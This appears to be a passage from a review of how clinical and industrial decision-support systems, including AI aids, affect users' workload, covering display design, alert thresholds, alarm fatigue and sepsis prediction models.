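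PedsGuide, a mobile decision-support tool, produced a much clearer fall in load. In *Impact of Mobile Device-Based Clinical Decision Support Tool on Guideline Adherence*, Richardson, Fouquet and colleagues (2019) asked 32 doctors to manage simulated infants with fever, using PedsGuide for some cases and a standard reference text for others. Average mental demand fell 46%, from 11.8 with the text to 6.34 with PedsGuide. The other five ratings fell too, with frustration dropping from 10 to 3.9. If the ratings ran from 0 to 20, as the numbers suggest, the six averages give raw scores of about 46 with the text and 23 with the tool. The doctors also followed the guideline more closely with PedsGuide, scoring 89% on the cases compared with 72% with the text.

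The reduction was smaller for an aid to massive transfusion, the rapid replacement of blood in a patient who is bleeding heavily. In *Clinical decision support versus a paper-based protocol for massive transfusion* (2023), 44 doctors and nurses managed simulated bleeds with the aid and with a paper protocol. The workload score was 64.5 with paper and 57.1 with the aid, a difference of 7.4 points, or 11.5%, although Gong and colleagues' summary puts the smallest reduction among decision aids at 7%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.4 to 12.5 points, so the true difference may be too small to matter or large enough to be useful. With the aid, people made 8.5 correct decisions an hour instead of 6.9 but completed about the same number of tasks.

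The review's other two imaging studies add little evidence. One reported lower workload among radiology trainees but gave no values, and the other asked 12 trainees in Zambia to rate their workload on a modified seven-point scale. Reported load clearly rose with only one decision aid in the review, the paediatric sepsis alert.

### Studies published since the review's search

The review's search ended in January 2026. Cheng, Manzano and colleagues have since tested an aid for cardiac arrest in children (*Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system on teamwork*, 2026). They randomly assigned 18 teams of three to use either the aid or a pocket card during a 12-minute simulation. A documenting nurse recorded events on a tablet, and the system used those entries to show the next steps on a wall screen. The team leader and medication nurse also wore headsets that showed prompts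 for their own jobs.

Team leaders' raw NASA-TLX scores were 15.0 points lower with the aid, and the documenting nurses' were 13.7 points lower. The leaders' mental demand fell by 27.9 points, but their physical demand rose by 10.4. They also reported less load on the Paas scale, a single question with nine possible answers. Four of the nine leaders with the aid were resuscitation instructors, compared with one of the nine without it, so the two groups were not perfectly matched.

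Cheng and colleagues conclude that the aid did not affect the medication nurses' workload, but these nurses' scores were 12.8 points lower with it, close to the reduction for documenting nurses. With nine nurses in each group, the result is compatible with either no effect or a reduction as large as the documenting nurses'.

TraumaFlow, a guideline-based aid, allows a rough comparison between simulation and real care. In *In vitro evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support system*, 14 medical students and senior residents managed simulated patients with severe injuries. With the aid, their average performance score rose from 6.6 to 11.6 points. Their ratings of mental stress fell from 72 to 55, a statistically significant drop, but the fall in their raw NASA-TLX score from 57 to 48 was not significant. The participants seem to have worked without the aid first, so practice may explain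 part of the improvement.

Bruckelt, Neumann and colleagues then followed 18 residents who used TraumaFlow in 30 real trauma cases (*Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system*, 2026). The average raw score was 35.0 with the aid and 34.7 in 10 cases without it. With so few comparison cases, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction. The residents also had to complete the usual paper form after using the software, and this duplicate work may have partly offset any reduction in workload.

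A researcher attended these cases when possible and noted 74 recommendations that called for something the team had not yet done or conflicted with its actions. The team carried out 37% of them, including steps it might otherwise have missed. It did not carry out or discuss 47%, and the researchers considered the remaining 16% inappropriate, such as advice to immobilise the neck of a patient with no sign of a neck injury. TraumaFlow may therefore have improved care without making the work feel easier. Some residents said the frequent prompts and detailed data entry took effort.

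In a survey of 131 mental health clinicians in England, clinicians reported lower cognitive load when an AI chatbot had collected and summarised information before an assessment (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026, *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*). They recalled assessments from the previous 30 days and rated them on five adapted NASA-TLX items. The clinicians knew which assessments had involved the chatbot, and the research team included staff of Limbic, which makes it. The result is useful mainly because it comes from everyday work, where favourable findings on decision aids are scarce.

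### What separates the aids that lowered load

PedsGuide, the transfusion aid and the cardiac arrest system all replaced something people would otherwise have had to read or remember. A doctor who follows steps on a phone doesn't have to search a reference text for them. With the prostate software, the radiologist still had to read the whole scan and also had to consider the software's findings. The sepsis alert added a warning to an examination the doctor still had to do.

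The kind of output may also matter. Guideline aids mostly show which agreed step comes next, and a trained clinician can often recognise whether that step makes sense. A detection system or risk model gives a finding or estimate for an individual patient, and checking it may require a fresh look at the evidence. The review groups all these tools under AI, but the results for guideline aids may not apply to systems that make predictions.

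TraumaFlow does not fit this account well. It guides people through a guideline and fills in part of the record, yet people reported almost the same load with and without it in real cases. Inappropriate prompts and duplicate paperwork might explain why its results differed from PedsGuide's.

The setting might also explain it. All three aids that clearly lowered load did so in simulations, while the prostate software, the sepsis alert and TraumaFlow showed no reduction in real clinical work. Simulations leave out interruptions, missing data and other patients, and their designers can choose cases that suit the aid. The studies also used different comparisons, and an app will look better against a dense reference text than against a routine that an experienced team knows by heart.

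There are too few studies to separate these explanations. Researchers would have to test versions of the same aid in the same setting, changing only whether it replaces a task or adds an output to check. They would also need to include wrong outputs, because people may find an aid effortless in a simulation where its advice is always right. For the diversion display, the evidence modestly supports starting with the fuel and deadline calculations that the crew would otherwise do by hand. There is less reason to expect that adding a recommended airport would reduce their load.

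## Arranging the display so that less has to be held in mind

A good layout saves mental work by showing people what they would otherwise have to remember or work out. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, used a simulated formaldehyde plant in which a pump draws methanol out of a storage tank and nitrogen flows in to fill the space and keep up the pressure. If the nitrogen stops while the pump keeps running, the pressure falls and the tank can buckle. An operator who gets a low-pressure alarm has to find the pressure, the nitrogen flow and the pump setting, recall what is normal for each, and decide which one is at fault.

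### What each technique saves

Designers who follow Christopher Wickens's proximity compatibility principle put information that people must combine close together and keep apart what they need to read on its own. If the nitrogen flow is on one screen and the pump setting on another, the operator has to remember one number while looking for the other. Putting them side by side removes that step, as does putting the lactate result next to a sepsis alert. A shared colour or a connecting line can link items that have to stay apart. Proximity makes the display harder to use when someone needs only one item and has to find it among the others, or when a designer lays one kind of information over another and people confuse the two.

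When a display shows the relation between two values as a shape, the operator doesn't have to calculate it. Suppose the display has one bar for nitrogen entering the tank and another for methanol leaving it, with a line joining their tops. The line is level when the flows match and tilts when they don't, so the operator sees the imbalance without subtracting. Exact values are hard to read from such shapes, so the numbers should stay available. A broken sensor also distorts the shape, so the operator may mistake a measurement fault for a process fault.

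If a display uses colour only for abnormal states, people don't have to compare every reading with a normal range they have memorised. One amber number is easy to find on a grey display. This benefit disappears if the designer also uses bright colours for decoration, or if a major fault turns half the screen amber. It also depends on whether the limits that trigger the colour are right for the case. A blood pressure in the normal range may be dangerously low for a patient whose pressure is usually high, and the display would leave it grey. Some people cannot tell red from green, so a symbol should accompany the colour.

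A trend chart saves users from having to remember earlier readings and estimate where they are heading. It helps most with anticipating changes, which is hard to do from a single current value. But a stretched axis can make a trivial change look alarming, and a line drawn between two blood tests a month apart suggests that the values in between are known. Software that fills a gap by repeating the last result can make a value look stable when nobody has measured it again.

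Hiding detail until someone asks for it spares people from sorting the important from the unimportant. It fails when they don't know they need the hidden item, or when opening it covers something else. Amazu and colleagues cite the official investigation of the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, where overlapping windows obscured some critical alarms and operators had to make an extra effort to switch between them.

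### Ecological interface design

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design in the late 1980s and early 1990s, drawing on research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. They were concerned with unforeseen faults, for which operators have no procedure. In their method, the designer starts from the process and its physical limits, then makes those limits visible. Much interface design starts instead from what users do now or say they want.

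To find out what to show, the designer describes the plant at five levels, together called the abstraction hierarchy. The table shows these levels for the methanol tank.

| Level | What it describes | The methanol tank |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Supply methanol steadily without damaging the tank |
| Abstract function | The laws that govern it | Pressure holds when the gas entering takes up the volume of the liquid leaving |
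| Generalised function | The processes involved | Pumping and pressurising |
| Physical function | The equipment and its capacity | Pump, nitrogen valve, backup supply |
| Physical form | Location, condition and appearance | Where the valve is and whether it has stuck |

Each level of the table shows how the level above it is achieved and why the level below it is there. If a screen shows only the equipment, the operator has to work out the upper levels mentally.

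Rasmussen's distinction between skills, rules and knowledge guides how to show this information. Skill-based behaviour, such as nudging a slider to keep the pressure steady, is practised and almost automatic. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a known response, such as switching to the backup supply when the main one fails. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to reason from how the process works, which usually demands the most working memory. An ecological display supports the first two, which leaves attention free for reasoning, and shows the relationships needed for that reasoning.

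Showing those relationships also helps an operator judge what an AI system proposes. Suppose the main nitrogen supply fails while the pump, at full power, removes 12 cubic metres of methanol an hour. The backup supply is starting up and so far provides 7 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour, measured at tank pressure. The system proposes running the pump at 70% power. If flow is proportional to power, the pump would still remove 8.4 cubic metres an hour, so the pressure would keep falling, though more slowly, until the backup supply matched that rate.

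An operator reading a table of numbers has to do that sum. If the display draws the proposed methanol flow as an outline beside the nitrogen bar, the operator can see that the outline is longer. They can then choose a setting of about 58% or less, or check that the pressure has room to fall for a while. A cockpit map could help the diverting crew in the same way by shading the area the aircraft can still reach by 14:50. Airport B would be on the edge of that area at 14:15, so the crew could see that a recommendation to go there any later was wrong.

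In both cases, people can check the proposal against a physical limit without following the computer's reasoning. This is easier, but it shows only whether the proposal is feasible. Several pump settings might keep the tank safe, and the bars would not show which one loses the least production.

Some evidence for the approach comes from process control simulations. In the 1990s, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente had a few people run a small simulated water-heating plant over six months, using either an ecological display or a conventional one. Average completion times were similar, but people with the conventional display were occasionally much slower. This suggests that the ecological display helps more by preventing occasional long delays than by speeding up routine work.

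The method is hardest to apply where the limits are uncertain. Engineers can write an equation for the balance of flows in a tank, but no equation as precise describes a child who may have sepsis. Designers have used the method in anaesthesia, where some bodily relationships are well understood. Drawing a doubtful relationship as a firm boundary would make it look more certain than it is.

### Where the AI output belongs

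In *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers on interfaces for health professionals and drew 12 reusable design patterns from them. They also interviewed 12 health professionals about when each pattern would help. Several of the patterns place AI output beside the patient data it concerns, or directly on top of it. For instance, a forecast continues the line of past measurements in the same chart, so a doctor can compare the two. If the system reports how much a blood result contributed to a prediction, that figure goes next to the result.

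Two interviewees warned that overlaying the two kinds of information could confuse users, and Sheng and colleagues suggest letting them switch the overlay off. Another option is to keep the views separate and draw a visual link from the AI's finding to the original measurements, though some users would need training to understand the link.

The catalogue also covers when to show the output. In one pattern, clinicians enter their own judgement before they see the AI's prediction, as some intensive care doctors preferred. Nine of the 12 interviewees thought this might help novices in particular. Three said that in an emergency such as sepsis, a high-risk prediction should appear immediately. Other patterns hide explanations and technical details of the model until someone asks for them. Three interviewees wanted the source of the training data shown without having to ask, so they could see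 whether the data came from their own hospital or another well-known one.

For the sepsis alert, this suggests keeping the measured values and their times in their usual place and adding the estimated risk beside them in a visibly different style. The doctor can then check the estimate by looking across at the values, and still has a complete record if the model fails. If the estimate were on its own page, the doctor would have to remember it while looking for the evidence.

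Sheng and colleagues tested the catalogue in a workshop where 14 designers used it to sketch interfaces. Seven used its patterns to simplify a crowded design. One had first shown all the patient data, predictions and supporting evidence together, then moved some of it behind a click. The workshop shows that designers find the catalogue usable, but neither it nor the interviews measured whether the resulting displays reduce clinicians' cognitive load.

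### AICare with junior and senior clinicians

AICare combines several of these techniques. It shows a patient's estimated risk as a curve across hospital visits, with selected test results drawn over it. A list of risk factors appears beside the curve, and selecting one adds its history to the chart. A language model writes a short summary.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AICare with 16 people from two nephrology departments and one obstetrics department in China. Most were doctors, but some were nurses or medical students. Each judged ten past cases, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same record. The nephrology staff estimated the risk that a patient with kidney failure would die within a year, and the obstetricians estimated the risk of preterm birth. Some of the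 model's predictions were wrong, and participants knew it could make errors.

The average raw NASA-TLX workload score was 41.6 with AICare and 47.5 without it (p = 0.023). The 5.9-point reduction is statistically significant but smaller than the 10 points that Gong and colleagues cite as mattering in practice. Time per case barely changed, at 118 seconds with AICare and 113 without. Accuracy was 72.5% with AICare and 62.5% without, but only eight clinicians were compared, and together they made 40 judgements in each condition. The difference is four correct judgements, which could easily be chance.

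The results look different when senior and junior clinicians are separated. The table gives each average without AICare, then with it, then the number of people measured.

| Measure | Senior clinicians | Junior clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (0–100) | 44.4 → 38.4 (9) | 51.5 → 45.7 (7) |
| Seconds per case | 114 → 132 (9) | 111 → 75 (3) |
| Correct judgements | 56% → 80% (5) | 73% → 60% (3) |
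| Confidence (1–5) | 3.5 → 3.7 (9) | 3.0 → 3.7 (7) |

Average workload fell by about six points among both junior and senior clinicians. Zhu and colleagues describe the fall as particularly pronounced among juniors because only theirs was statistically significant. Behaviour differed much more, with seniors more often inspecting individual points on the risk curve and moving between the patient's history and current state. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as seniors testing the AI's logic while juniors used its summary to structure their thinking.

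The junior results could also reflect over-reliance, a risk Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Juniors worked faster and felt surer but were right less often, as one would expect if they checked too little. But the fall in accuracy amounts to two judgements among three people, so it is only a reason to look for the effect in a larger study. It is also unclear who was in each group. The paper defines juniors as having up to five years' experience, and its list of participants contains five such people, but the workload analysis includes seven juniors.

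Participants rated the risk curve the most useful part of AICare, but several called the chart "messy" and "overwhelming" when it had more than one test result laid over it. One senior nurse wanted the main curve to stand out more. The time axis also had to suit the specialty, with calendar dates for kidney patients and weeks of pregnancy in obstetrics. The comparison display had neither interactive charts nor predictions, so the results cannot separate the benefit of a better layout from that of the AI.

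### Headsets in a simulated cardiac arrest

The cardiac arrest aid tested by Cheng and colleagues displays guideline steps rather than a model's predictions, so its effects are easier to attribute to presentation. The 27.9-point fall in team leaders' mental demand may partly reflect how hard the pocket card was to use, since the reader has to search small print that covers every situation. The leader's headset showed four virtual panels with the guideline for the child's current heart rhythm, the current and next tasks with timers, drug information, and reversible causes of the arrest. The medication nurse saw only the drugs to prepare and a dose reference with the calculations already done.

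The layout may also explain the 10.4-point rise in leaders' physical demand. Cheng and colleagues suspect that leaders had to keep turning to see all four panels. If so, the design reduced searching on the card but added searching around the room, and fewer panels might work better.

The leader entered no data, while the medication nurse had to press virtual buttons to record prepared drugs and turn pages. That difference may explain why the nurses' overall workload did not clearly fall, although their frustration was 31.6 points lower. The team scored 39.2 out of 54 for teamwork with the aid and 35.8 without it, but leadership ratings were almost identical.

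The trial cannot show which part of the system helped, because teams used the headsets, a large wall screen and a documentation tablet together. Teams with the aid also rehearsed a scenario verbally, while the others spent the same time reviewing the card and discussing their approach. Cheng and colleagues chose the number of teams to detect a difference in time to the first dose of adrenaline, so the workload results need repeating in a larger trial.

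### Comparing support tools in a control room

Amazu and colleagues ran their formaldehyde plant experiments at the Politecnico di Torino with 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students. They divided them into four equal groups:

- paper procedures and an alarm list entirely in white
- paper procedures and alarms coloured by priority
- coloured alarms and procedures on the screen
- coloured alarms, procedures on the screen and suggestions from an AI system

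Each person handled three faults of increasing difficulty, using three screens. Afterwards, they rated how well the tools had supported them.

In the first scenario, the average rating for help in telling priorities apart was 2.81 with white alarms and 4.38 with coloured ones. The gap was similar in the other two. These ratings are little evidence of a difference in performance, since people were bound to give a low rating to help they had not received. In the second scenario, the group with coloured alarms also rated the paper procedures higher, at 4.57 compared with 4.05 for the group with white alarms. The colours may have helped people find the right page, but the difference could also be due to chance, since there were many comparisons and the other two scenarios showed no such effect.

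AI suggestions did not significantly change how people rated the procedures. In the easiest scenario, the average rating was 4.23 in the group without AI and 4.26 in the group with it; in the hardest, the averages were 3.32 and 3.10. The paper gives the top of the rating scale as 5 in one place and 7 in another, so the scores are safer to compare with each other than to interpret on their own. They also do not measure workload or how well people controlled the plant. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports lower perceived workload and better situation awareness with a similar AI system in a chemical control room, though only for the scenarios it tested.

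The researchers' observations during the sessions are more useful to a designer. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that several people did not immediately notice the AI's suggestion. Others tried to follow it alongside the on-screen procedure, which contained much of the same information, and stopped using the AI when the two seemed to conflict. Some turned to the AI only when they had too little time to follow the procedure in full.

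One participant shut down the plant while trying to close a window, because the close and emergency shutdown buttons were both blue. Amazu and colleagues recommend separating such controls and using the same names and number of decimal places in the procedure and on the display. They also advise delaying AI suggestions so that operators use their own judgement first. That could work for a slow fault, but in an urgent one the delay might make suggestions even easier to miss.

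### Redesigning the tank display

The following redesign is hypothetical, but it starts from problems seen in the Torino control room. The main nitrogen supply has failed. The right-hand screen shows a long white alarm list, an index of procedures and a box in which the AI proposes running the pump at 70%. The left-hand screen shows the tank, with its pressure, nitrogen flow and pump setting as separate numbers. The operator has to remember those three values, their normal ranges, the proposed setting and the current step of the procedure, which is more than a person can comfortably hold in working memory.

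In the new version, selecting the low-pressure alarm opens a single tank view. The nitrogen and methanol flows appear as two bars joined by a line, and a dashed outline on the methanol bar shows the AI's proposal. Below them, a chart shows the pressure over the past half hour and marks the lowest safe value. Everything is grey except the pressure reading, which is amber because it has crossed its warning limit.

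The current procedure step appears next to the pump control. The AI's proposal is shown as a suggested value for that step, so the operator has only one set of instructions to follow. If the proposal differs from the procedure, a label marks the difference. Valve history and the model's details open in a reserved panel that cannot cover the alarms. The shutdown button has its own colour and position.

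The operator can now see the imbalance, how quickly the pressure is falling and whether the proposed pump setting would stop it. They still have to decide whether to cut production further or wait for the backup supply. The view also makes the accuracy of the two flow sensors more important, because a wrong reading would make the display convincing but false. The pressure chart is a check on them because it uses a different sensor. If the bars are level and the pressure keeps falling, the operator should suspect a faulty flow reading or a leak, and distrust any AI proposal that relies on the same flow data.

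## Choosing when the system should alert the person

An alert can reach someone who isn't looking at the display, but it interrupts their other work. The designer therefore has to decide how likely and how serious a problem must be before the system sends one. That threshold depends heavily on how rare the problem is.

### How rarity produces false alerts

Suppose a hospital department sees 1,000 patients and 20 of them (2%) have sepsis. The software has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 16 of the 20 and misses four. Its specificity is 90%, so it wrongly flags 10% of the 980 patients without sepsis, or 98 people. Only 14% of the alerts (16 of 114) are correct, a share called the positive predictive value. If each check takes five minutes, staff spend 9.5 hours checking alerts, including more than eight hours on patients without sepsis.

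Most such software calculates a risk score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms (higher specificity) but more missed cases. The figures below are invented to illustrate this trade-off.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Alerts that are right | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
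| Low | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 4 | 14% | 9.5 hours |
| Middle | 70% | 95% | 14 | 49 | 6 | 22% | 5.3 hours |
| High | 50% | 99% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 1.7 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds four more patients and takes about 54 minutes of checking for each. Lowering it from middle to low finds two more and takes more than two hours for each. Whether the second change is worthwhile depends on what else the staff have to do and whether they would have noticed those two patients without an alert.

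Far fewer than 2% of children who arrive at an emergency department have sepsis. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reported sepsis in 0.34% of visits after two departments introduced an alert. At that rate, if software had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 1 in 38 of its alerts would be correct.

Even accurate models can trigger many false alerts. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* tested models on 719,298 visits, excluding children who already had sepsis while the models were collecting data. More than 92% of the time, the models ranked a child who would develop sepsis above one who would not. *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (Children's Hospital Association, 2026) reports that thresholds low enough to catch most cases still triggered 45 to 68 evaluations for every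 child who went on to develop sepsis. If each evaluation took five minutes, staff would spend roughly four to six hours checking for each child found.

Published accuracy figures can also understate how many false alerts staff will see. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with a widely used patient record system. Over 31,951 hospital stays, the model's positive predictive value was 14.5% by the usual method, which uses each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, but only 4% when every prediction was counted separately. A nurse who received an alert for every high score would check about 25 alerts to find a correct one, compared with about seven if the system flagged each patient only once.

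A model's measured performance also depends on how the disease is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three common definitions to 198,494 patient encounters and found that the same model's positive predictive value and warning time varied between them. A hospital comparing two products therefore needs figures based on the same definition, and preferably on its own patients.

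An alert can also be right but too late to be useful. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, notes that the Epic model's reported success in identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data recorded before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. If these percentages measure how often the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without, as such figures usually do, 53% is barely better than chance. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from data on tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already suspected sepsis.

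### What frequent false alerts do to behaviour

Alarm fatigue occurs when people become less responsive to alarms after hearing or seeing many that need no action. They answer more slowly, silence alarms before finding the cause, or dismiss messages without reading them. Some also match their response rate to the alarm's reliability, answering about half of the alarms from a system that is right half the time. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found this pattern in about 90% of participants in a 1995 laboratory experiment.

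Matching can cause a more sensitive system to help fewer patients. At the low threshold in the table, people who responded to a random 14% of alerts would respond to only about two of the 16 true ones. At the high threshold, they would respond to half of the alerts, including about five of the ten true ones. Real staff don't choose at random, because a nurse can see whether a child is playing or lying limp, but the example shows why sensitivity measured without users can mislead.

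Hospitals usually track alert fatigue through override rates, the share of alerts that people dismiss or do not act on. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

A high override rate is hard to interpret without knowing which alerts people rejected. If 12% of alerts are right, a doctor with perfect judgement would reject 88% of them. A doctor who dismissed every alert without looking would reject 100%, and would miss every case that the alerts could have caught. To tell the two apart, someone has to review a sample of overridden alerts and what happened to the patients. An alert may also go unacknowledged because a nurse went straight to the patient.

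Repeated alerts also work poorly for delivering anything that needs thought. *lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* (2025) describes a hospital that attached short training material to a sepsis alert for nurses. The alert fired more than 30,000 times during the study, but the material got only 30 views, and delays in giving antibiotics did not improve.

### What sepsis alerts have achieved

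Early results for adults are mixed. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* summarises a 2021 external validation of the first Epic model, in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. The review contrasts this model with TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which Adams and colleagues studied in more than 590,000 patient encounters. In their 2022 results, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts clinicians acted on within three hours than among those whose alerts were not acted on in that time.

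The TREWS result is weaker evidence than it may first appear, because it compares patients whose alerts got a prompt response with patients whose alerts got a slow response or none. Clinicians decided which alerts to act on, and they may have responded fastest to patients with clear signs of sepsis and a good chance of recovery. Adjustment can account only for recorded differences between patients. The study supports responding promptly to a credible alert, but it did not randomly assign patients to care with or without the system.

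*From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Kim and colleagues of 22 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency departments. Mortality was 19% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). The paper also cites a review by Hwang and colleagues, which found that accuracy varied and effects on care were mixed. An average benefit across many systems is therefore weak evidence that a particular one will help, especially because hospitals often introduce alerts together with training and new treatment protocols.

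The evidence for children is more limited. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* studied a pop-up that prompted nurses to call clinicians together for a brief discussion of the child. After the alert was introduced, the average time to a first dose of fluid fell by 16.7 minutes. The time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Mortality among children with sepsis fell from 6.1% to 4.7%, which could be due to chance. The departments also identified sepsis slightly more often afterwards, so the later group may have included milder cases. The model performed less well than the vendor had reported.

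Kandaswamy and colleagues' 2025 study at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta found that staff workload scores rose from 43 to 57 with an alert. *Assessment of Healthcare Provider Workload in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a median score of 50.6 for medical tasks, so the work went from somewhat easier than typical to somewhat harder. Gong and colleagues report that staff still rated their trust in the model at 3.8 out of 5. People can find an alert reasonably trustworthy and still find it tiring, so a trust survey cannot replace a workload measure.

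A randomised trial is a better test of whether children benefit. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes a trial in four paediatric emergency departments, which began using a prediction tool at different times over five ten-week periods. The aim was to start treatment before shock, when circulation fails. In CU Anschutz's *3 Qs for QI*, an interview about what appears to be the same trial, the researchers say that outcomes did not change across the whole population, although clinicians saw the tool as an unobtrusive safety net. The hospitals had been working to improve sepsis care for ten years, which left less room for an alert to help, so a department with slower care might gain more.

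### Deciding how an alert reaches someone

After setting a threshold, designers still have to decide whether an alert interrupts or waits in a list, whether it appears once or repeatedly, and whether it goes to the doctor or to someone else. Joshi and colleagues interviewed 21 leaders at 15 US medical centres for *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. The leaders named tuning alerts as a major barrier to using sepsis tools, along with fitting the tools into the workflow and winning clinicians' acceptance.

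Process industries have formal guidance on how many alarms a person can handle. The US standard ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response, so a message that requires no action should not be an alarm. Under the standard, about six alarms an hour per operator is acceptable, about 12 is the most an operator can manage, and more than ten in ten minutes is a flood. The British guide EEMUA 191 similarly recommends no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. For systems with three priority levels, ISA-18.2 suggests making about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, because the highest priority loses its meaning if operators see it constantly.

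A hospital could meet these rates and still have a bad alert. If the department in the example saw 200 patients a day, the low threshold would produce about 23 alerts, or roughly one an hour, and 86% of them would be false. The industrial limits are meant for systems where nearly every alarm needs a response, and they count every alarm that reaches one operator. A nurse also hears alarms from monitors and infusion pumps, so those count toward the limit too.

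The international standard for medical equipment alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, bases priority on how bad the harm could be and how soon it could happen. If ignoring the problem could cause death or irreversible injury, the alarm has high priority when the harm would be immediate or prompt, and medium priority when it would be delayed. For reversible injury, the priority is high if the harm would be immediate, medium if prompt and low if delayed. This works well for a disconnected ventilator, which the equipment can detect reliably, but it doesn't account for how likely a prediction is to be wrong. A 3% chance of sepsis and a 60% chance involve the same possible harm, but only the second clearly justifies interrupting a doctor. Designers of predictive alerts also have to weigh how likely the condition is, and the displayed risk has to match how often patients actually develop it.

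Whether the system should interrupt also depends on what would happen if the person saw the information later. The crew can choose airport B only until 14:10, so an interruption at 14:05 could preserve that option, while news about onward connections can stay in a list. A list doesn't break anyone's concentration, but it works only if someone opens it. The system can put an item in the list first, then interrupt as the deadline approaches.

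Grouping alarms by cause reduces the number of messages when one fault sets off several alarms. If the nitrogen supply fails at the methanol tank, the operator needs one message about the supply, with the low flow and falling pressure listed beneath it. Grouping becomes dangerous when the software assigns an alarm to the wrong cause. A leak that starts a minute later would also lower the pressure, and the operator might never see it as a separate fault. A new reading that the first fault cannot explain should produce its own alarm.

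Suppressing repeat alerts addresses the gap that Tuttle and colleagues found between patients and predictions. A doctor who has examined a child and decided against sepsis gains nothing from the same alert ten minutes later. Once the doctor records a reason, the system could stop repeating the alert for a set period, then alert again if the risk jumps or a new lactate result arrives. Without such conditions, suppressing alerts could hide that a child is getting worse. ISA-18.2 similarly allows operators to "shelve" an alarm for a limited time, so that nobody forgets it.

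Sending alerts to someone else first can spare the doctor some of the checking. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes COMPOSER, a model whose alerts went to nurses, who passed about 55% of them on to physicians. Nurses open patients' records often, whereas an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and won't see a pop-up until they open that patient's record. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes a similar arrangement for Sepsis Watch, in which rapid-response nurses monitored the model and told emergency physicians about patients they were worried about. The system's designers also replaced a continuous risk score with three coloured categories to make the risk easier to read.

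Routing alerts to nurses first moves much of the checking to them and may not reduce the total. It helps when the nurses have more time or can reach the patient sooner. But a nurse may fail to pass on a true alert, so hospitals need to follow up the patients whose alerts the nurses did not pass on.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Language models can produce alerts about a much wider range of problems. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines AI Consult at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. AI Consult reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and looks for likely errors. Most visits there are less urgent than those in an emergency department, but the study is unusually informative about alert design.

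An earlier version of the system gave advice only when clinicians pressed a button, which they did in about 60% of visits. The new version runs each time a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. If it finds no concern, it shows a green tick. For a moderate concern, it shows a yellow bell that the clinician can open or ignore. For a serious one, it shows a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, although they can still keep their original decision.

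Penda's team first planned to run the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but testing showed that by then clinicians had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Testing also showed that without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. In one version, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check of unfinished notes, which could set off a chain of pointless pop-ups. The team kept missing vital signs as a red alert but relaxed the rules on incomplete patient histories, because meeting them would have changed the clinic's way of working too much. They chose GPT-4o, now an old model, partly for its speed, and re-engineered the software to answer in under three seconds on average.

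Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, though the visits in their paper's two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The table shows how much less often they found errors in the records of clinicians who had it.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits for each error avoided |
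|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

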